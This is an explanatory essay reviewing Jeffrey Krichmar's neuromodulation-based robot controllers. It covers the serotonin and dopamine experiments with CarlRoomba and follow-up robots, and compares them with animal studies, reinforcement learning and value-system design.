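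Krichmar's example of high serotonin is a 1998 study by Heisler and colleagues of mice that lack the 5-HT1A receptor. These mice spent less time in the center and were less likely to approach a new object. *The role of the serotonergic and GABA system in translational approaches* reports greater anxiety in several strains of such mice, although the result depends on the test. Krichmar's explanation is that serotonin cells use this receptor to restrain their own firing, so mice without it should have more serotonin. *Functional Selectivity and Antidepressant Activity of Serotonin 1A Receptor Ligands* points out that these mice also lack the receptor on the cells that receive serotonin, so a rise in serotonin would be only part of the change.

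Mice without the serotonin transporter, the protein that carries out re-uptake, are a closer match for a robot with a long τ. In *Altered 5-HT2C receptor agonist-induced responses and 5-HT2C receptor RNA editing*, such mice made fewer visits to the center of an open field than normal mice. In *More and Less Fear in Serotonin Transporter Knockout Mice*, they spent 3.5 percent of their time on the exposed arms of a raised maze, compared with 7.6 percent for normal mice. Both results agree with the robot's behavior. However, the mice without the transporter also moved less in general in both studies, and a less active mouse will visit the center less often whether or not it is anxious.

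Lowering the robot's serotonin made it bolder, much as people on a tryptophan-depleting diet become less averse to harm. But when Blokland and colleagues gave rats a similar diet in 2002, the rats became more anxious in the open field. Krichmar replies that the diet lowers serotonin by only about 40 percent in rats, compared with 80 to 90 percent in humans, and suggests trying a more moderate change in τ. I don't expect this to help. For the same series of events, a shorter τ can only lower the robot's serotonin level, so a moderate cut should still make the robot somewhat bolder.

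People also respond differently to lowered serotonin, which made some players of the Hawk-Dove game more aggressive and others less so, according to *CARL Lab at the University of California, Irvine* (IEEE Intelligent Informatics Bulletin, 2013).

The frontal cuts have a similar problem. In 2000, Lacroix and colleagues found that rats with medial prefrontal lesions were no more anxious than intact rats in the open field, though they were more anxious in tests that involved learned fear. Krichmar answers that the model lacks the kind of learning needed for conditioning and that later versions may need it. This would explain why the robot can't reproduce the learned-fear result, but not why it became anxious in the open field when the rats did not. A better reply might be that the lesions differ. Krichmar cut only the link to serotonin, whereas removing the model's whole medial prefrontal area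 would also delete Wall Follow and Find Home.

The comparisons for dopamine are looser but raise no conflict. Krichmar cites evidence that rats moved around and explored new objects more on cocaine, which raises dopamine, and that rats stopped climbing a barrier for a larger reward when a drug blocked dopamine.

All these comparisons are qualitative, and the measurements differ. Experimenters record where a mouse is, while Krichmar recorded which behavior the controller had selected. A robot wandering across the center therefore counted as anxious if the selected behavior was Find Home.

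### What the wiring decides in advance

Much of the outcome follows from the design. Krichmar connected light to serotonin, and serotonin to the two behaviors classed as anxious, so the robot's retreat from the light shows mainly that the connections worked. A longer τ was bound to prolong the effect. He also used preliminary simulations to choose weights that let a burst drive action selection efficiently. He set the threshold so that the robot would pick a new behavior four or five times a minute.

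The timing of the control robot's recovery was a real result, even though Krichmar had chosen the time constants with a four-minute session in mind. The robot's own movements determined which objects and bumps it met next, so the design did not completely fix its behavior. The robot also did not dither or get stuck in one behavior, although a controller with this many feedback loops could easily have done either.

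The frontal cuts are more informative because both time constants stayed at 50. Serotonin therefore decayed at the same rate in both robots, yet the control robot recovered from the light and the robot without feedback to serotonin did not. Jasinska and colleagues had proposed in 2012 that the medial prefrontal cortex calms the serotonin system once an animal has handled a stressful event. CarlRoomba gives this proposal some support by showing that such a loop can work in a robot, but the Lacroix result is a reason to doubt that real brains work this way.

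Cutting the feedback to serotonin also had a much larger effect than cutting the feedback to dopamine. Krichmar attributes the difference to serotonin's inhibition of dopamine, which is consistent with the model's arithmetic. With both tonic levels at 1, no events and silent frontal neurons, the serotonin neuron is at 0.50 and the dopamine neuron at 0.27, so the circuit favors caution by default. Krichmar predicts that the brain's anxious system similarly restrains its curious system. The prediction depends on the inhibition running mainly from serotonin to dopamine, and he describes whether it does as an open question.

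The paper's hypothesis is that high serotonin causes withdrawal *by suppressing dopamine*, but none of the seven conditions removes the connection from serotonin to dopamine. Without that connection, light would still excite Wall Follow and Find Home, which would still compete with the curious behaviors, so the robot might have become just as anxious. An eighth condition with only this weight set to zero would have tested the hypothesis directly.

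Five runs per condition are probably enough to show the largest differences, such as between recovering and not recovering at all. They are too few to show much about the smaller effect of high dopamine, or about the robot that ignored the light in "about 50%" of its trials, which must mean two or three of the five runs.

### The Georgia Southern robots

Biswanath Samanta's group at Georgia Southern University tried the scheme on its own robots. In *Neuromodulation Based Control of an Autonomous Robot*, Prince (2013) ran a version in a cluttered laboratory on an iRobot Create with five ultrasonic sensors. In *Neuromodulation Based Control of Autonomous Robots on a Cloud Computing Platform*, Muhammad (2014) adapted the 2012 network to Turtlebots, small wheeled research robots with a depth camera, and put up to four in one room.

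Muhammad gave the robots three modes. In the risk-averse mode, bumps excited serotonin, and the robot mostly followed walls. In the risk-taking mode, bumps excited dopamine instead, and that change alone made the robot mostly explore. The distracted mode was the same as the risk-taking one, except that the filter neurons were always fully active. The distracted robot switched behavior faster than the others, which repeats Krichmar's 2012 finding on different hardware. The evidence is thin, though, because each cycle took about 14 seconds, so a five-minute run allowed only about 21 decisions.

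With two robots in the room, the risk-taking one began to follow the risk-averse one, which kept to the wall and looked for its dock. Muhammad calls this predatory. A simpler description is that the risk-taking robot detected the other as an object, and its network responded to objects by exploring them. In a run with three robots, one in risk-taking mode wandered into an open area, encountered no events that could change its behavior, and stayed in its default Wall Follow state throughout.

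Muhammad also replaced the single neurons with groups of spiking neurons, up to 2,804 in total, using a simulator that Krichmar's laboratory had helped develop. Overall behavior was similar, but the filter, with only four neurons, sometimes failed to suppress repeated events. One risk-taking robot kept detecting the dock's beam, which excited serotonin, and its network showed mostly serotonin activity throughout the run. Muhammad concluded that the spiking model still needed tuning. Krichmar had done such tuning in simulation before the CarlRoomba experiments.

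## What the framework implies for agents driven by values

CarlRoomba could switch between curious and anxious behavior only because Krichmar had decided that objects were promising and bright light was dangerous. He thinks every autonomous robot needs built-in judgments of this kind. *Design Principles for Neurorobotics* recommends a value system, which it describes as a basic assumption about what is good and bad for the robot's health and well-being. In his 2015 slides, Krichmar credits the principle to Rolf Pfeifer and Josh Bongard's book *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think*.

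The main argument for value systems, made by Chiba and Krichmar (2020) in *Neurobiologically Inspired Self-Monitoring Systems*, is that a robot cannot learn which sights and sounds predict something good unless something already counts as good. One of Krichmar and Edelman's early robots "tasted" metal objects by measuring how well they conducted electricity. Its designers had decided which tastes were good, and the robot learned to recognize the good objects by sight and sound, pick them up and put the others down. Innate values also let such robots explore without catastrophic failure.

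A reinforcement learner also needs a designer to define its reward, so this argument doesn't favor neuromodulation. Krichmar differs from reinforcement learning in holding that an agent needs other kinds of value besides reward. In *Value and Reward Based Learning in Neurorobots*, Krichmar and Röhrbein list attention, vigilance, impulsiveness, mood and risk alongside reward, and count the hormone oxytocin as a value system because it affects trust.

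### Is reward enough?

In 2010, Krichmar criticized reward-driven robots for neglecting attention, novelty and threat. He repeated the criticism in 2012, replacing "threat" with "risk", and added that a fitness measure specified by the designer constrains evolutionary robots. This second criticism applies equally to a value system, which the designer also specifies.

As a description of reinforcement learning in 2026, the complaint is out of date. Researchers now often add a curiosity reward, for example

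total reward = task reward + β × (error in predicting what happens next),

where β sets how much novelty counts. With β at 0.5, a new corridor that produces a prediction error of 0.8 earns a bonus of 0.4. Once the robot knows the corridor and the error has fallen to 0.1, the bonus is 0.05. The method has a well-known weakness: a screen showing random noise never becomes predictable, so it keeps paying out. One remedy is to reward improvement in prediction instead. *Design Principles for Neurorobotics* describes an experiment in which Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues gave a Sony robot dog a motivation to explore. The dog started with situations that were easy to learn, moved on to harder ones and avoided those where it could learn nothing. They published that work in 2007, a year before Krichmar's framework.

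Risk-sensitive methods deal with threat. Suppose one route always earns 5 points, while another earns 8 points 95 percent of the time and loses 40 the rest. The second route has the higher average, 5.6, so an ordinary learner prefers it. A risk-sensitive learner might instead compare the average of the worst tenth of outcomes, which is 5 for the first route and −16 for the second, and take the first. Other researchers separate reward and punishment, much as Krichmar does, in a line of work that goes back at least to 2001 and includes *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

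Chiba and Krichmar acknowledge that attention has also become a standard part of artificial neural networks. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) even describes dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline as working together to support reinforcement learning, which leaves little of the contrast that Krichmar drew.

A narrower criticism still holds, which is that designers commonly fix β and the tolerance for risk in advance, or change them on a schedule, whereas a neuromodulatory controller changes comparable settings within seconds of an important event. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) reports growing interest in deep learning algorithms that adjust their learning rates or connections in this way. But an engineer using reinforcement learning can also make β depend on recent events, and Krichmar's robot experiments do not compare the two approaches.

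### Trade-offs instead of a single goal

*Design Principles for Neurorobotics* advises designers to build in opposing motivations. It recommends trade-offs between reward and punishment, boldness and withdrawal, exploring and exploiting, foraging and defending territory, stress and calm, and social and solitary behavior, as well as between two kinds of uncertainty.

An invented example shows what this adds. A robot can collect an object worth 6 points at a risk worth 4, and it scores the trip as

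score = gain − caution × risk.

If caution is always 1, the score is 2 and the robot always goes. If a recent fright has raised caution to 2, the score is −2 and the robot stays put. The gain and the risk are the same in both cases, but the robot's recent history has changed how much weight it gives the risk relative to the gain.

Lola Cañamero's group has done some testing of the social trade-off with robots that could ask a human caregiver for help or learn on their own. Too much contact stressed the robot and made it reject the caregiver, while too little left it isolated. Krichmar and Hwu know of little work on stress and calm, though they suggest that a machine far from a power source could work intensively during a mission and then switch to a low-power mode.

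They expect trade-offs to make robots' behavior "more interesting and more realistic". Those are good aims for a model of an animal. A warehouse operator would want to know whether such a robot also does its job better, and the paper offers little evidence on that.

A single scale from bold to withdrawn may also be too simple to describe the biology. Chiba and Krichmar cite a 2019 finding that serotonin cells in the raphe nucleus promote escape under severe threat but suppress movement when the threat is milder. A robot with a single serotonin level that always sends it to the wall does not model this switch.

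### Starting cautious, and the "neurotic" robot

The 2013 robot also illustrates a simple policy of starting cautiously in unfamiliar places and taking more risks as conditions allow. Its serotonin level was high at first, which tended to keep it near the walls.

The robot's serotonin decays at a fixed rate if no new event gets through the attention filter, whether the robot has inspected the arena or sat in a corner. Chiba and Krichmar are therefore generous when they write that it became curious once it "sensed the environment was safe". The robot's lasting wariness would also start to fade during a persistent danger. If the light stayed on, it would keep exciting the serotonin neuron, but the filter would soon stop it from raising the tonic level. A robot outside the laboratory would need better evidence of safety than the absence of new alarms.

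*Soon, 'neurotic' robots that think like humans* (2014), a Press Trust of India story in Business Standard, reported that scientists were making robots more "neurotic" to help them make smarter decisions. It said the robots showed signs of obsessive-compulsive disorder or were afraid of open spaces, and quoted Krichmar describing one as "so anxious it would never cross the room". Its practical example was a search-and-rescue drone that might stay put in bad weather instead of risking itself to complete its mission.

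The story conflates two uses of the robot. The robot that would not cross the room resembles the one in the high-serotonin condition, which Krichmar included to study how anxiety might work. The drone would need ordinary caution that ends when the weather improves. Krichmar seems to have been amused by the coverage, since his 2015 slides show a similar clipping from Business Insider India under the heading "It's called Neurorobotic not Neurotic".

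"Imagine if your autonomous vehicle was neurotic," Lionel Robert, a University of Michigan professor who studies robots, told NPR. "That's not a trait you'd be happy with" (Hindi, 2025, *Robert: People love confident robots, but relate more to anxious ones*). Robert was discussing a University of Chicago study, not Krichmar's work. The study found that people feel a deeper emotional connection to robots that seem uncertain. His objection is to a personality trait, and a car can brake for a vague shape in the fog without seeming nervous. Still, the objection applies to any controller that keeps a robot cautious after the danger has passed.

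### Patience in the park

A self-driving car can also be too patient. Xing, Zou and Krichmar (2019), in *Neuromodulated Patience for Robot and Self-Driving Vehicle Navigation*, give the example of one stuck at a four-way stop because human drivers keep going out of turn. They wanted a signal that would eventually make the car go, and based it on experiments by Miyazaki and colleagues in which mice waited longer for a reward when their serotonin cells were more active.

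The robot, a six-wheeled vehicle controlled by an Android phone, had to visit a series of GPS waypoints 50 to 60 meters apart. If it lost patience with one, it skipped to a randomly chosen later one. It expected each waypoint to take about 40 seconds, give or take 20. Low serotonin set its prior belief that it would succeed to 50 percent, and high serotonin set it to 95 percent.

The formula printed in the paper appears to contain an error, since taken literally it makes high serotonin shorten the wait. Bayes' rule shows the intended idea. The table gives the probability that the robot will still reach the waypoint, calculated from those expectations:

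| Seconds without success | Low serotonin | High serotonin |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 33% | 90% |
| 60 | 14% | 75% |
| 80 | 2% | 30% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2.5% |

The robot ran six trials in a flat park with low serotonin and six with high serotonin. It skipped nine waypoints with low serotonin, after 68 seconds on average, and two with high serotonin, after 97 seconds. The team then tested it in a hilly park on the Irvine campus, where tall buildings and trees interfered with GPS. Even with high serotonin, it gave up on a waypoint in all four trials there, after about 98 seconds.

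In another trial there, the robot learned to follow the sidewalk and reached every waypoint. It took 6 minutes 40 seconds, compared with an average of 6 minutes 1 second when it took shortcuts. The sidewalk following used conventional deep reinforcement learning, with a reward for staying on the path and a penalty for leaving it, so Krichmar's own laboratory was by then combining the two approaches.

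Xing and colleagues did not intend their trials as a benchmark, and the results do not show which level of patience is best. The experimenters set serotonin by hand, although the paper suggests linking it to battery level or having the reinforcement learner adjust it. Serotonin's role has changed since 2013, when high levels made CarlRoomba abandon exploration for the wall. High serotonin now makes the robot persist with its task, which is closer to Doya's view that serotonin controls how much future reward counts.

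### The four chemicals in later software

The framework's clearest descendant is CARLsim 6, the latest major version of a simulator for spiking neural networks. According to Niedermeier's *Neuromodulation*, part of the simulator's documentation, it supports all four neuromodulators equally, and each group of simulated neurons can have its own level of each. Niedermeier cites the 2008 paper and designed a neuron type that fires steadily at low input and in bursts at high input, following Krichmar's account of tonic and phasic activity. In one example, noradrenaline promotes exploration, serotonin suppresses it, and the two cancel when balanced. The documentation still lists the rules from Krichmar's 2009, 2012 and 2013 robot models as "planned", so anyone rebuilding CarlRoomba may have to write some of it themselves.

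Descendants of Krichmar's framework are harder to identify among the learning agents of 2025 and 2026. *ZenBrain* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, has four channels named after the same neuromodulators. Its dopamine channel controls exploration, noradrenaline the learning rate, serotonin how patiently it consolidates memories, and acetylcholine how much attention new information gets. Dopamine and serotonin oppose each other. The description of these channels cites Aston-Jones and Cohen, and Daw and colleagues, but not Krichmar, so the system seems to have been developed independently from the same biology. *ZenBrain* is also closer to Doya's work because it uses the neuromodulators to set the parameters of a learning process. Its "phasic" bursts have a half-life of five minutes, so they resemble CarlRoomba's tonic levels more than bursts in the brain.

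### Values without a body

In *Design Principles for Neurorobotics*, Krichmar and Hwu concede that connecting a robot's values to its body is an unsolved problem. Pain, hunger, thirst and fatigue drive an animal's values, but a robot has no such drives. CarlRoomba, for example, retreated from a light that could not hurt it. Krichmar and Hwu write that without bodily drives, a value system does not signal how urgent a need is, and they suggest tying a robot's hunger to its battery.

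Roboticists had already built robots that maintained their own energy supply. Krichmar's 2010 chapter describes Doya's Cyber Rodents, two-wheeled robots that searched the floor for battery packs to recharge from. In a 2018 study by Lones, Lewis and Cañamero, which *Design Principles for Neurorobotics* summarizes, one simulated hormone tracked a robot's battery and another its internal temperature, which depended on how much it moved and how warm its surroundings were. Searching for food drained the battery and heated the robot, but it would starve if it didn't search. At times it became aggressive and pushed objects aside to reach food, which used even more energy. The hormones kept the robot within comfortable limits in simple environments. In more complex ones, it also needed a second system, modelled on epigenetic change, to monitor and adjust the hormones.

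Chiba and Krichmar propose a broader solution, a self-monitoring system with three levels. Reflexes handle immediate events, a middle level maintains the machine's health, and a planning level predicts what will happen next. The middle level combines homeostasis, which holds a quantity such as temperature at a set point, with allostasis, which anticipates demands and moves the set point. People under prolonged stress may produce less thyroid hormone, which saves energy but somewhat impairs short-term memory. A robot low on power might similarly save energy by moving more slowly.

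Chiba and Krichmar's best example of a machine that responds to its own condition is a six-legged robot by Cully and colleagues. When the robot detected damage to a leg, it searched a stored repertoire of gaits for one that should still work. However, Chiba and Krichmar's article is a review and does not include a test of a robot with all three levels.

Both approaches give a robot's values real consequences, because a robot that ignores its battery will stop. But a computer that shuts down when it overheats partly meets this standard too, and nobody would say it suffers from the heat. A bodily signal can make a need urgent, but it doesn't ensure that the robot's overall priorities are sensible.

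### A target that the robot could not reach

In *A Robot Model of OC-Spectrum Disorders*, Lewis, Fineberg and Cañamero (2019) modeled compulsive grooming, in which an animal grooms itself so much that it neglects other needs, by building a robot with a faulty drive. They theorized that compulsions persist when the signal that a job is finished never arrives.

The robot was 5 centimeters across and moved around a small arena with two "food" patches and two plastic posts. Rubbing against a post improved the simulated condition of its outer surface. That condition, like the robot's energy and physical integrity, ran from 0 to 1,000. The robot "died" if energy or integrity reached zero, whereas a poor surface did it no harm. Several times a second, it calculated the strength of each motivation as

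motivation = deficit + deficit × 0.05 × cue,

where the deficit is the target minus the current value, and the cue, from 0 to 100, measures how strongly the robot senses the relevant resource nearby. The team changed only the target for the robot's surface and ran each version 20 times, for up to six minutes.

| Surface target | Deaths in 20 runs | Time grooming | Time eating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (reachable) | 2 | 34.5% | 21.3% |
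| 1,100 (unreachable) | 3 | 39.4% | 20.6% |
| 1,200 (unreachable) | 19 | 64.9% | 13.0% |

In 17 of the 19 deaths at the highest target, the robot ran out of energy while grooming a surface that was already perfect. With a target of 1,200, a perfect surface still leaves a deficit of 200, and a post with the strongest cue raises the motivation to groom to 200 + 200 × 0.05 × 100 = 1,200. Hunger with no food in range cannot override this, because it peaks at 1,000, when the robot is already dead. With a target of 1,100, the same calculation gives 600, so hunger takes over once energy falls below 400.

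Robots with the smaller error, a target of 1,100, scored slightly higher on average well-being than those with the correct target, though the difference was not statistically significant. A designer who tested only that error might have concluded that an ambitious target was harmless.

This robot used Cañamero's motivational system rather than Krichmar's four chemicals. But CarlRoomba failed in a similar way when Krichmar cut the frontal feedback that normally ended its anxious state.

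### How values act, and which values to have

The grooming robot acted on its strongest motivation at each step, as its designers intended, but one of its values was wrong. A better method of action selection might have limited the damage, for instance by giving hunger priority whenever energy ran low. It could not have corrected the value that made the robot keep grooming a surface that was already perfect.

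Krichmar's framework describes how values drive action, through which events trigger a signal, how long the signal lasts and how it determines what the robot does. It leaves the choice of values to the designer. CARL's builders decided which signals were good and bad, and the rescue drone's designers would have to make the same kind of decision with more at stake. A serotonin-like signal could make the drone wait out a storm, but someone has to decide how much risk to the drone is acceptable when a person is stranded below.

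Krichmar has discussed which values to build into robots, but mostly in terms of what benefits the robot. Chiba and Krichmar recommend preferences that keep field robots connected and in good working order, and *Design Principles for Neurorobotics* defines value by what is good for the robot itself. That paper comes closest to considering the interests of others when it notes that social bonding takes energy, possibly at the expense of one's own health, and recommends a balance. It does not specify how a designer should find that balance, or what a robot should do when its own good conflicts with its user's.

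None of the journal articles from 2002 to 2025 in Krichmar's *Curriculum Vitae* has a title about AI safety or choosing an agent's values. Titles are weak evidence of what someone has discussed, and Krichmar's opinions on either subject can't be inferred from them. The closest topics are explainable AI and the interpretability of reinforcement learning, which concern how people can understand what a trained system is doing.
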